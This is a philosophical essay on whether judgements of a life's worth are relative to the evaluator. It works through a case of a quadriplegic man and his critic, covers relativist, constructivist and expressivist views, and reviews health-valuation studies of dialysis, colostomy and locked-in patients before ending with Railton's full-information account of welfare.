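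That may be all the clinic's numbers show. Tom's mother and the stranger agree that treatment would raise Tom's welfare by 10, and differ only in how much weight they give it. But a difference in weight can't explain a dispute about whether his life is worth living, because no positive weight can turn a good life into a bad one. If the rest of Tom's life will bring him 20 units of welfare, his mother values it at 60 and the stranger at 20. If it will bring him −20, they value it at −60 and −20. Tom and Alan disagree about whether the unweighted figure is positive or negative, so a realist about welfare could accept evaluator relativity and still insist that one of them is mistaken.

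An evaluator's position can also include the time at which they evaluate. Many people would rather learn that they had a very painful operation yesterday than that they face a moderately painful one today. If we value the pains at −30 and −10, they prefer the −30 once it is in the past, although they would have chosen the −10 if both were still in the future. Hammerton points out that this seems to apply only to our own lives. We would rather someone we love avoided the worse pain, whichever day it falls on.

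Hammerton is less convinced that value is relative to location, which the philosopher James Dreier has suggested it might be if we have stronger duties to people near us. People everywhere can agree that it is good when someone helps those nearby, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't have to change from place to place. Dreier also suggests that value might be relative to which possible world is actual. Suppose we can create many happy people at a small cost to ourselves. If we do, their happiness outweighs our loss. If we don't, they never exist, and on some views the happiness they would have had doesn't matter. Whichever we choose, we can later rank our own world higher. This can't help us choose, but Dreier thinks it explains why we could feel content either way.

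Relative rankings can also be bad for the people who act on them. Suppose two mothers can each give 10 units of welfare to her own child or 15 to the other's, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each counts her own child three times, so keeping the benefit is worth 30 to her and giving it away is worth 15. If both keep it, each values the result at 3 × 10 + 10 = 40, but if both give it away, each values it at 3 × 15 + 15 = 60. Regan treats cases like this as a reason to prefer neutral rankings. Hammerton thinks we can repair relative rankings by having each mother rank cooperation above any outcome without it, though he admits that the repair looks a bit ad hoc.

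### Whose standards make it true

To make Tom's dispute with Alan relative, the evaluator has to affect Tom's welfare itself and not just its importance. The realist formula *W* = *f*(*A*, *L*), which covers only Tom's attitudes and the rest of his life, then becomes

*W* = *f*(*A*, *L*, *E*),

where *E* stands for an evaluator's standards. If *E* requires independence, *W* is negative. If *E* gives most weight to work and friendship, *W* is positive, although *A* and *L* are exactly the same. The relativist then has to say whose standards *E* refers to.

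Gilbert Harman and James Dreier held that the standards behind value judgments belong to the speaker. Harman, who defended moral relativism from 1975 onwards, compared moral claims with claims about motion. A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track and still relative to the seat, and there is no further fact about whether he is *really* moving. Harman thought that moral claims are likewise incomplete until we supply a moral framework. In *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990), Dreier compared "good" with words like "I", which refer to different things when different people use them. On his account, what a speaker calls good depends on that speaker's own motivating attitudes, which would explain why people usually want to promote what they call good.

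Both were writing about morality, but the same account could apply to welfare. On that account, when Tom says "My life is worth living", he means by standards like his, and when Alan says "Tom's life isn't worth living", he means by standards like Alan's. Both statements are true, and they don't contradict each other.

In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane thinks *E* belongs to whoever is assessing the claim. On his account, Tom accepts and Alan rejects the same claim. It is true as Tom assesses it and false as Alan assesses it, and it has no truth value independent of an assessor.

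The two accounts differ over what Tom should now say about his own past judgments. Suppose that at thirty-nine, when he valued independence as much as Alan does now, Tom said that life as a quadriplegic would not be worth living. On Dreier's account, what he said was true, because his standards at the time determined what he meant, so at fifty he has nothing to take back. On MacFarlane's account, he should take it back, because it is false by the standards he has now. MacFarlane points to people who loved fish sticks as children and now say they were wrong about how good fish sticks are. Tom would probably say something similar. But a realist can explain this at least as well, and MacFarlane's account has the odd consequence that if Tom returned to his old standards at sixty, he would have to take back what he said at fifty.

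### What follows from Tom's own values

Sharon Street, who challenged realists with an evolutionary argument, is herself a constructivist. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that constructivism is a distinct account of what value is. On this account, a claim about reasons or value is true if it follows from within "the practical point of view", roughly the outlook of a creature that already values some things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a Kantian version, on which some requirements bind every rational being because they come from reason itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* classifies Street's version as Humean, after David Hume. On a Humean version, what follows depends on what the creature happens to value.

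On a relativist account, a person can still be mistaken about whether he has a reason to live. If Tom values his work and his friends, and can have them only by staying alive, he has a reason to stay alive, even on a bad morning when he can't see it.

Alan's attitudes don't come into this. They may settle what Alan has reason to do, such as whether he should refuse treatment if he is ever paralysed himself. But Tom's reasons follow from what Tom values, and Alan is wrong if he denies them. So although people often class Humean constructivism as a kind of relativism, it makes this claim about Tom true no matter who is judging. (Reasons to live aren't quite the same as welfare, since Tom might go on only for his wife's sake. But a constructivist could treat his welfare in the same way, as what he has reason to want for himself.)

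Schwartz and Velasco (2019) see a problem in the phrase "the practical point of view". Their example is the claim that Ann has reason to buy a calculator. The point of view could be Ann's own or that of agents in general, and they argue that the claim doesn't follow on either reading. If they are right, Street still has to explain which point of view makes it true that Tom has a reason to live.

### Expressing an attitude instead of stating a fact

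Expressivists think that to judge a life worth living is to have an attitude towards it, and that to say so is to express that attitude. Someone who says "Tom's life is worth living" might be expressing a desire for his life to go on, for his own sake. Expressivists therefore think it is a mistake to look for whatever makes the sentence true. A. J. Ayer gave a blunt version of this view for ethics in the 1930s, and Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have since developed subtler ones.

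Expressivism differs from speaker relativism because expressing an attitude isn't the same as reporting it. If Alan says "I can't stand the thought of depending on people", he reports a feeling, and Tom can agree that Alan has it. But if Alan expresses that feeling by saying "Tom's life isn't worth living", Tom can't agree unless he shares it. Many expressivists add that calling a claim true just repeats the claim. Tom can therefore say it is true that his life is worth living, and that it would be true whatever Alan thought. He can also deny that Alan's view is "true for Alan", unless that just means Alan holds it.

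But people also use evaluative words without expressing an attitude. Alan might say, "If Tom's life is worth living, then the ambulance crew were right to revive him," without favouring Tom's life. Yet if we add that Tom's life is worth living, it follows that the crew were right. This is easy to explain if "worth living" means the same thing in both sentences, and harder if its meaning lies in an attitude that only one of them expresses. Expressivists have proposed several solutions to this, the Frege–Geach problem, but none is generally accepted. The more of a realist's sentences expressivists can also use, the harder it becomes to distinguish the two views.

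### What Tom and Alan are arguing about

If Tom and Alan are both right, it is hard to see why they should argue. Sometimes people who evaluate an outcome differently do have nothing to argue about. In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity (2015) imagines two parents whose children are competing for a job. One parent is delighted with the outcome and the other is disappointed, and anyone who asked which of them was correct would have misunderstood. They are like card players on opposite sides of a table, one of whom says the draw pile is on the left while the other says it is on the right.

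Other judgements are harder to explain this way. Cullity asks whether the pleasure some people get from violent pornography is good or bad, and people who give different answers do seem to contradict each other. Tom's dispute with Alan seems more like this case. Tom is telling Alan that Alan is wrong, not that Tom's life suits Tom's own standards, which Alan has known for a year.

Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, offers a useful test for accounts on which the reference of "good" depends on the speaker, as the reference of "I" does. If Hans says "I am in Boston", Franz can sensibly reply, "Hans speaks truly, but I am not in Boston." If "worth living" worked this way, Tom could just as sensibly say, "Alan speaks truly when he says 'Tom's life isn't worth living', but my life is worth living." But people don't talk this way, and Tom's statement sounds like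 a contradiction.

Harman answers that people can disagree in attitude even when their claims are compatible. Alan wouldn't want a life like Tom's to be prolonged, Tom does, and they can't both get their way. Harman even suggested that relativists could use moral words in a special way to express this kind of conflict. This is a reasonable account of the disagreement, but it is the expressivist's. If the conflict of attitudes explains the disagreement, it isn't clear why we also need two relative truths.

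MacFarlane does better, because on his view Tom and Alan are at least discussing the same claim, and nobody can accept both of their verdicts, so each must call the other's false. Someone might object that a philosopher looking on can see that each is right by his own standards, so neither has missed anything. MacFarlane would answer that the philosopher also has standards, and will find one of the verdicts false as soon as he assesses them. This preserves the disagreement, but the drawback is that Tom can call Alan wrong without being able to point to anything Alan should have noticed.

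Evaluator-relative rankings don't have this difficulty, because their defenders never meant all judgements to conflict. Hammerton says that each evaluator should recognise the other's ranking as correct relative to the other. Tom's mother can think it better, relative to her, that the clinic treats Tom, and still agree that another patient's mother acts rightly in asking the clinic to treat her own child. The value of the outcome varies between evaluators, but whether a particular person acted rightly has a single answer, because it depends on that person's own ranking.

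Regan also objects that if Tom's mother must pursue what is best relative to her, and the other mother asks her for advice, it seems she should give bad advice that helps Tom. Hammerton replies that manipulating people herself can also be very bad relative to her, so that she ranks it below being honest and losing the appointment.

### Good, good for, and orange

Schroeder's main objection is that he doesn't understand what "good relative to" means. He compares the theory that everyone ought to do what is best relative to them with what he calls Agent-Relative Orangeology, on which everyone ought to bring about the most of what is orange-relative-to them. If "good-relative-to" is just a technical term, the two theories differ only in name, and nobody finds Agent-Relative Orangeology appealing. A defender of relative value therefore needs a relation that people understood before the theory.

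"Good for" already refers to a person's well-being, so it should not be used to mean "good relative to", even though it is the obvious candidate. A mother who goes without sleep to look after a sick child does what is worse for herself, but she may still bring about what is better relative to her. Hammerton and Fletcher agree that the two ideas must be kept apart. In *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, Fletcher distinguishes what contributes to a person's well-being from what the person believes to be good and what the person has reason to favour.

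Schroeder also considers the phrase "good from someone's point of view". If this means that the person believes it is good, then relative value is only a belief about ordinary value, and the belief may be false. If it means that the person could truly say "It is good", then "from someone's point of view" should work the same way with other claims. But Sen, who published an article in a certain journal in 1982, could truly say "I published an article there", and it makes no sense for Schroeder to say "From Sen's point of view, I published an article there".

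One reply from defenders of relative value is that people already speak of value this way. Hammerton imagines a parent who rescues two strangers' children from a flood and lets their own child drown. Someone might say that the parent should have seen that, from their position as a parent, their own child's drowning was worse. This is ordinary moral blame and doesn't concern the parent's own interests.

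The more developed reply explains value in terms of fitting attitudes. Cullity suggests that something is good relative to me if it is fitting for me to favour it. A plate of oysters may be desirable for one person and not for another, and a daughter's new job may deserve more celebration from her father than from his neighbour. This account distinguishes relative value from what the evaluator happens to feel. If depression leaves the father unmoved, he has failed to respond to something that is still good relative to him. Fritzson (2016), in *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, proposes instead that a person's favourable and unfavourable attitudes determine the perspective to which value is relative. This seems to make it harder to say what the depressed father is missing.

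Schroeder anticipated the appeal to fittingness. He argued that if "good" always means "good relative to someone", then something can be neutrally good only if it is good relative to everyone. But his opponents also hold that an outcome can be neutrally worse and yet better relative to one person, as when the clinic treats Tom instead of the other two. That outcome would have to be worse relative to everyone, including Tom's mother, and also better relative to her. Hammerton reports two ways out. Jussi Suikkanen takes neutral value to be value relative to an impartial spectator, so an outcome can be neutrally worse without being worse relative to Tom's mother. Michael Smith distinguishes between the features that make an outcome good. Anyone can appreciate that somebody's pain has stopped, but the fact that *my son's* pain has stopped counts only for his parents. Either answer removes the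 contradiction, so Schroeder's objection looks much weaker.

But the relation they have defended isn't relativism about welfare. In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet (2010) is sceptical of many claims about relative value, but he thinks it can be fitting for a parent to be more strongly against their own child's suffering than a distant child's, even if the two are equally bad in neutral terms. Regan was prepared to grant something close to this about the broken leg. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) argues that evaluator relativity belongs in the theory of practical reasoning, not the theory of value. That seems right in Tom's case. His mother should want his pain to stop more strongly than a stranger should, but when either of them wants something *for Tom's sake*, they should want the same things for him.

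### A judge who likes agony

Suppose a torturer gives his victim's welfare a weight of −1. If the agony lowers the victim's welfare by 50 units, the torturer values it at (−1) × (−50) = 50. The formula for *V* allows this. Regan points out that Sen's formal framework allows anyone to assign evaluators arbitrary points of view, such as one that gives wilderness great weight and another that ignores it. A defender of objective rankings can reply that the torturer's ranking is incorrect, because being Tom's mother justifies the extra weight she gives his welfare, but nothing about being a torturer makes it fitting to celebrate someone's agony.

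Views that start from an evaluator's actual attitudes can't give this answer. By the torturer's standards, "It is good that he is in agony" may be true when he says it. Harman accepted this kind of consequence. He thought it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, because that implies Hitler shared our reasons not to do it, but he thought we can still call Hitler evil. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torture above everything, if there could be one, would have reason to torture people. She adds that he would be very unlike any human being we know, and that the rest of us would have excellent reason to stop him. For MacFarlane, what the torturer says is false as we assess it. An expressivist will condemn the torturer, and will also condemn anyone who thinks that enjoying cruelty makes it all right. Many people will still feel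 that something is missing, because they think the torturer is wrong in a way that doesn't depend on us.

The torturer, like the sadist who enjoys Tom's pain, can admit that the agony is bad *for the victim*. To challenge relativism about welfare, we need a stranger case, in which someone wants the agony for the victim's own sake. An inquisitor might want this if he believed that it would save the man from hell, but that is a belief about what will happen next, and it may be false. Without that belief, he would have to regard pure agony as a benefit to the person who suffers it, and it is hard to believe that someone who thinks this is judging welfare at all.

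A relativist could say exactly that. Perhaps a standpoint counts as a standpoint on someone's welfare only if it treats agony as bad for them, just as a way of scoring a race has to take some account of who finished first. This is a good reply, but it makes "agony is bad for the person who suffers it" true relative to every possible evaluator of welfare, which is almost everything a realist could want on that point. Relativists could still argue about lives like Tom's, which contain several good and bad things, and where the verdict depends on how to weigh them.

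### Whether Tom has the last word

Most people would also say that Tom's verdict on his own life deserves more respect than Alan's, but it isn't obvious that a relativist can agree. Hammerton distinguishes weak relativity, in which each ranking is relative to an evaluator, from strong relativity, in which different evaluators also have different correct rankings. For example, if "better" meant what the speaker would prefer with fully informed and coherent preferences, it would be weakly relative to speakers. It might not be strongly relative, because everyone's preferences might agree once they were informed and coherent.

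Now suppose a relativist adopts the rule that everyone must judge a life by the standards of the person living it. When the life is Tom's, *E* is always Tom's standards, whoever is judging. But his standards are among his attitudes, so *E* is already part of *A*, and

*f*(*A*, *L*, *E*) becomes *f*(*A*, *L*).

Alan's standards no longer count, and Alan is wrong about Tom's life. The rule gives Tom authority only by replacing relativism about his welfare with the ordinary view that his welfare depends on what he cares about. Street's constructivism seems to lead to much the same view.

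Alternatively, the relativist can treat respect for the subject's verdict as one standard among many. Tom's wife may hold that nobody is entitled to overrule a man about his own life, so Tom's verdict is decisive by her standards but not by Alan's. She can tell Alan that he is wrong, as MacFarlane allows, and she can keep him from having a say in Tom's treatment. But Tom's verdict then has authority only for people who already share her standard. That may include nearly everyone he will ever meet, but it excludes people like Alan, against whom he most needs that authority.

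## How judgements of a life change with the judge's position

Health researchers have measured real versions of Tom and Alan's disagreement since the 1970s. They ask people with an illness or disability how good life with it is, ask people without it the same question, and compare the answers. People with the condition usually give the higher rating. Judgements can change with the judge's position for several reasons, most of which a realist can accept, so this gap is weaker evidence for relativism than it first appears.

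### Trading time for health

Many of these studies use a method called time trade-off. People imagine living with a health condition for a fixed time and then dying, and say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest in full health. If someone thinks *x* months in full health would be as good as *t* months with the condition, the condition has a value of *x*/*t*.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a survey that put this question to people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. They had to imagine that they had 120 months to live. The median answer was that they would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowel function, which gives

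(120 − 18) / 120 = 102 / 120 = 0.85.

If people would give up 15% of their remaining life to live without a colostomy, a year with one counts as 0.85 of a healthy year on the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) scale. It counts as 1 for someone who wouldn't give up any time.

*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares how about 200 people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and 221 members of the public valued the same imagined states. Severe disease scored 0.73 from the patients and 0.65 from the public, and severe disease with fistulas (abnormal channels near the anus) scored 0.69 and 0.59. The two groups hardly differed on mild disease, at 0.87 and 0.88. Part of the gap on severe disease arises because 30% of the patients would not shorten their lives at all to escape it, compared with 10% of the public. The patients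 don't seem to be more reluctant in general to shorten their lives, since the figures for mild disease were 58% and 56%.

Patients and healthy people can value life with an illness differently, and this affects which treatments look worthwhile. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study in which people on dialysis for kidney failure rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. If we treat these ratings as QALY values, ten years on dialysis are worth 5.6 years of full health by the patients' rating and 3.9 by the public's. A transplant that gave a patient ten years of full health instead would add 4.4 healthy years by the patients' rating and 6.1 by the public's. So the patients' higher rating strengthens the case for keeping them alive on dialysis but weakens the case for curing them.

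Health services usually rely on the public's valuations of health states. *Factors associated with health state valuations* (2026) analyses a survey of such valuations in Jordan, whose 301 participants gave their own health an average score of 81. In *Leber hereditary optic neuropathy* (2025), 362 British and Irish adults valued written descriptions of life with an inherited disease that damages sight, and 120 of them also completed a time trade-off. To value children's health, researchers usually ask adults to answer for an imagined ten-year-old. This perspective can change the values, so *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L* (Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that the same Hungarian adults gave for themselves and for a child.

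People with a condition sometimes rate it worse than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) report in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that pain patients gave pain lower values than people without it did. The researchers had expected this because they thought outsiders would underestimate a condition that, unlike one requiring a wheelchair, has no clear outward sign.

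### A week of moods on dialysis

Patients might rate their lives highly because they want to seem brave or have forgotten their bad days. To avoid this problem, Riis and colleagues gave hand-held computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people matched to them by age, race, sex and education. For a week the computers beeped at random times during the day, and people recorded how they had been feeling just before each beep, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Most people answered about forty times. They also estimated their usual mood before and after the week, and afterwards imagined their mood in other states of health.

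| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate of a typical week, made afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The recorded difference between dialysis patients and healthy people was only 0.13, which could easily be chance. This shows that healthy people greatly overestimated the effect, but the study was too small to detect a difference of 0.13 reliably, so dialysis may still have some effect on mood.

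The patients made a smaller mistake in the same direction. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, but similar healthy people averaged 0.83. Unlike Marsh's Anita, who had no experience of hearing, these patients had once been well, yet they still seem to have overestimated how much better they would have felt without dialysis.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the cheerful ones may have been more willing. Riis and colleagues checked this by giving a short questionnaire to patients who had declined. Those who answered put their average mood at 0.74, almost the same as the 0.70 that the participants recorded. This is reassuring, but a questionnaire estimate is weaker evidence than a week of mood ratings prompted by a beeper.

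### Happy, but willing to give up years

In *Misremembering colostomies* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 95 people with a colostomy, 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. On the time trade-off, former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Their valuations were about as low as the public's, even though people who have lived both with and without a condition seem well placed to value it.

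Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have relied on a theory of what a colostomy does to a person, much as the public does, rather than on memory. Their memories could also have been accurate, if people who expect surgeons to reverse a colostomy adapt to it less well than people who know it is permanent. Either way, we can't safely assume that whoever has tried both lives is the best judge of them. If surgeons could cure Tom at sixty, he might then rate his present life almost as low as he did at thirty-nine.

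Current patients can seem inconsistent too. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that the colostomy patients who would give up 18 months of life were in about the same mood as people without colostomies. Many dialysis patients say they would give up more than half their remaining years for normal kidneys. If these patients are about as happy as everyone else, it is hard to see what they would gain from the trade.

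Loewenstein and Ubel answer that people care about more than their moods. A dialysis patient may want to travel freely, or to have opportunities that they might never use. On a desire theory of welfare, the illness could make life much worse even if it left the patient's mood unchanged. A hedonist would have to say that someone who gives up ten years of life for new kidneys and gets no happier has made a terrible choice. So people who agree about every patient's moods and desires can still disagree about how bad dialysis is, because they have different theories of welfare.

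### The disability paradox and locked-in syndrome

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many people with serious and lasting disabilities say their lives are good when most outsiders think they live badly. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. This small majority hardly shows that disability makes no difference. The finding is a paradox only if one starts out trusting the outsiders, and some writers deny that there is any paradox.

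Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves people conscious but paralysed and unable to speak, so many communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition. They received 91 replies (54%) and excluded 26 that lacked data on quality of life.

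The remaining 65 patients rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period of their lives before the syndrome. Forty-seven (72%) gave a rating of zero or above, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. Their median rating was +3, and the median for the other 18 was −4.

Because 103 of the 168 patients are missing from this result, the true share who were happy could be anywhere from 28% (47 patients), if all the missing patients were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the sample look happier than locked-in patients generally are. For example, the patients who skipped the questions on well-being were in more pain, and everyone needed a helper to communicate their answers. Still, 47 people said they were happy in a condition that many outsiders think nobody could bear.

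Only about half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Of all the patients, 58% didn't want this, although just 7% expressed a wish for euthanasia. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* reports answers to a similar question from 3,332 people attending conferences, about half of them doctors or other clinicians. In that survey, 75% opposed withdrawing treatment from locked-in patients, but 56% wouldn't want to be kept alive in that condition themselves. The 58% and the 56% aren't strictly comparable, because refusing resuscitation isn't the same as refusing to be kept alive. But patients and outsiders may disagree less about whether to prolong such a life than about how happy it is.

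Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Following the same people over time helps separate these possibilities. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of them reported a stable or improved quality of life. This suggests that contentment can last, though only patients who lived until 2013 could answer twice.

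### Why people in Kerala report more illness

Even if every locked-in patient had replied and said that life was good, they could all have been wrong. Amartya Sen's idea of positional objectivity helps explain how. A judgement is positionally objective if anyone in the same position would make it. Everyone on earth sees the sun and the moon as about the same size, whatever they want or feel. This is a correct report of how they look from earth, but someone who knew nothing else about astronomy might conclude that the two really are the same size. Sen calls this kind of mistake an objective illusion.

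Sen's main example compares two Indian states. People in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar, but they also report much more illness. If we judged health by self-reports, we would conclude that Bihar was healthier. Sen attributes the difference in reporting to Kerala's better schooling and access to doctors, which help people recognise illnesses that people in Bihar take for granted. The economist T. N. Srinivasan and his co-authors describe this view as also explaining why Americans report so much illness. Sen (2002), in *Health*, warns that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading, although he thinks a good doctor will be interested in the patient's view as well as the pathologist's.

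Not everyone accepts this explanation of the gap. Chronic diseases such as diabetes become more common where people live longer, so people in Kerala may report more illness partly because they have more of it. Prinja, Jeyashree and colleagues (2015), in *Wealth related inequalities in self reported morbidity*, examined this possibility with survey data from both states. If they are right to take it seriously, the difference may not come entirely from what people notice. But Sen's more general claim doesn't depend on this example, because an untreated illness can seem normal in a village where everyone has it.

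Tom may be under a similar illusion. Perhaps everyone who has spent ten years in a wheelchair forgets what it was like to walk by the sea, and so overrates life without it. Outsiders may have their own illusion, since anyone who watches a friend feed Tom will notice his paralysis before anything else about him. Agreement within a group doesn't show which group is mistaken. In India, Sen could check what people said against how long they lived. We have no equally neutral check on Tom's welfare, and on some questions, such as how much his shoulder hurts, no observer is better placed than he is.

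### Why the ratings differ

At least three things could explain why patients and outsiders give different ratings. As before, a person's welfare is *f*(*A*, *L*), where *A* stands for their attitudes and *L* for the rest of their life. When people rate a life, they also have to turn their judgement into a number. If *s* stands for the way they do this, the rating is

*R* = *s*(*f*(*A*, *L*)).

An outsider might have a false picture of *L*, use the scale differently and so have a different *s*, or have different values and so a different *A*.

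There is good evidence that outsiders lack information. The healthy people in the dialysis study were badly wrong in their predictions about mood. Loewenstein and Ubel also describe an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events from their own lives and considered whether their feelings about them had faded faster than expected. Afterwards, they rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly, as we would expect if they had simply been forgetting that people adapt.

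But when the researchers repeated the exercise with time trade-off and the standard gamble, people who had been reminded that they would adapt were not significantly less willing to give up years, or risk death, to avoid the condition. One exercise may have been too weak to change such a serious choice. Or participants may have understood that they would be fairly happy in a wheelchair and still have wanted very much to walk. Some information may also be impossible to convey this way, if the philosopher L. A. Paul is right that people can't know what certain experiences are like without having them.

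People can also use the scale differently. Two people who agree about a life might give it 60 and 75 because one saves high marks for perfection. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, stress that anyone rating a health condition must decide what the numbers mean as well as how bad the condition is. Someone who has spent months in intensive care may call an ordinary Tuesday "very pleasant". This happens to some extent. Loewenstein and Ubel found that older people have a different idea of "perfect health" from younger people.

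Rankings can test this explanation. If patients just gave higher numbers to everything, they would still put conditions in the same order as outsiders. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people with and without diabetes or emphysema, a lung disease, rated one of those illnesses along with 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. Patients didn't give higher scores across the board, and they ranked their own illness as less severe compared with the other circumstances than people without it did. A different use of the scale can't explain that difference in order. It also has trouble explaining judgements of pain, where patients give lower values than outsiders do.

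People's memories of their health can differ from the ratings they gave at the time, which makes the question harder. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with spinal cord injuries rated their health on three occasions. Between the second and third, their average rating fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the third occasion they recalled an improvement of 0.06, so they remembered their earlier health as 0.08 worse than they had rated it at the time. Perhaps their standards had risen, so that they would now give the same health a lower number, or perhaps they assumed that they must have been getting better, and we can't determine which from the ratings alone.

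### When people come to value different things

Patients' values may also change. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy locked-in patients had reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy ones kept those of their previous lives. Tom might have cared most about climbing at thirty-nine and care most about friendship at fifty. If so, he and his younger self could know the same facts and use the same scale, and still rate his life differently.

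The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives one reason why people's view of their past might change. In *The View from Here* (2013), he discusses a girl who decides to have a child at fourteen. She has strong reasons to wait, since a child born later would have a better start in life. But once she has a daughter whom she loves, she can't wholeheartedly wish she had waited, because this daughter would then never have existed. Wallace argues that if we affirm the people and projects we are attached to, we are also under pressure to affirm whatever was necessary for them, including things we had good reason to avoid. On his view, the girl's decision was still a mistake, even though she now affirms it.

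Suppose Tom met his closest friend on the spinal ward. He might sincerely say that he wouldn't change anything about his past. Alan would be wrong to conclude from this that the accident had made Tom better off, and so would Tom. Tom could be glad of a past that led to this friendship and still think that he would have had a better life without the accident, with other friends and the use of his legs.

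Attachment explains less of the health survey results. The dialysis patients thought they would have been happier if they had never been ill, so they weren't glad to have had kidney failure. Time trade-off questions are also about the future. Tom can refuse to wish the accident away and still want a cure tomorrow, since he would keep his friend. The months and years that patients would give up for full health suggest that many of them still value what they have lost.

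If two groups rate a life differently because one lacks information, someone has made a mistake, and the gap is no evidence for relativism. Nor is it evidence if the groups use the rating scale differently, because they may not disagree about the life. Changed values look like better evidence for relativism, but a realist who thinks welfare depends on the subject's attitudes can explain them too. Healthy people who rate life on dialysis usually imagine themselves on dialysis with their current values, while patients rate their own lives by the values they hold as patients. The two groups are therefore judging different subjects, and both could be right.

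To support relativism, a study would need different evaluators to judge the same person's life with the same information. Relatives and carers come closest to meeting this condition. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that locked-in patients have a better quality of life than their carers and relatives tend to assume. Carers and relatives know the patient well, but they may still be wrong about how the patient feels. Researchers could show them a week of the patient's recorded moods and an account of what the patient cares about. If some of them still thought the life was bad for the patient, as Alan does after a year with Tom, missing information would be a much less likely explanation for the disagreement, though no survey could show that they were weighing the facts correctly.

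## Whether a fully informed judge would escape their own standpoint

Some philosophers define the value of a life by what a person with complete information would want, though nobody has complete information about any life, even their own. On a full-information account, what is good for Tom is whatever he would want for himself if he knew all the facts about the lives open to him and could vividly imagine living each one. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, thinks John Stuart Mill helped to inspire the idea, because Mill compared two things by asking which one people fully acquainted with both prefer. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed or endorsed versions of it.

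In most of these accounts, the informed judge of Tom's life is an improved version of Tom rather than of Alan, so the judge keeps Tom's standpoint. Norlin (1995) points out that people tend to confuse having full information with reaching a perspective from which things look the same to everyone. A relativist could also define value by what fully informed people want and still expect them to want different things.

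### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon put him right. Railton explains why the milk isn't good for Lonnie, although he wants it, roughly as follows:

1. Take the actual Lonnie, with his own body, tastes and circumstances.
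2. Give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and perfect powers of reasoning and imagination. Call the result Lonnie-Plus.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place.
4. Find the facts about Lonnie that lead Lonnie-Plus to his answer. Those facts make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

Step 3 doesn't depend on what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because his needs differ from Lonnie's. As crazy88 and a co-author note in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows. If we considered only what fully informed people want for themselves, we would have to conclude that it is never good for anyone to learn anything.

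Step 4 makes Railton a realist. On his view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus wants this, and facts of the same kind explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller, perks up when he drinks water. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus with a person who knows all the relevant physics and puts the chance of a certain rate of decay in some uranium at one in five. The laws of physics, not the person's judgement, make the chance one in five, and they also explain the judgement.

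Suppose Tom wants to give up some painful exercises for his shoulder. Tom-Plus knows how much Tom hates them, and that another month would end the burning pain. If Tom-Plus would want Tom to carry on, then carrying on is good for Tom, and Tom, Alan and the doctor could all be wrong about it. In the formula *W* = *f*(*A*, *L*), Railton corrects Tom's attitudes, *A*, but he doesn't add a term for an outside evaluator. He also doesn't assume that everyone has the same interests, and allows that some people may need, in order to flourish, things that the rest of us find repulsive.

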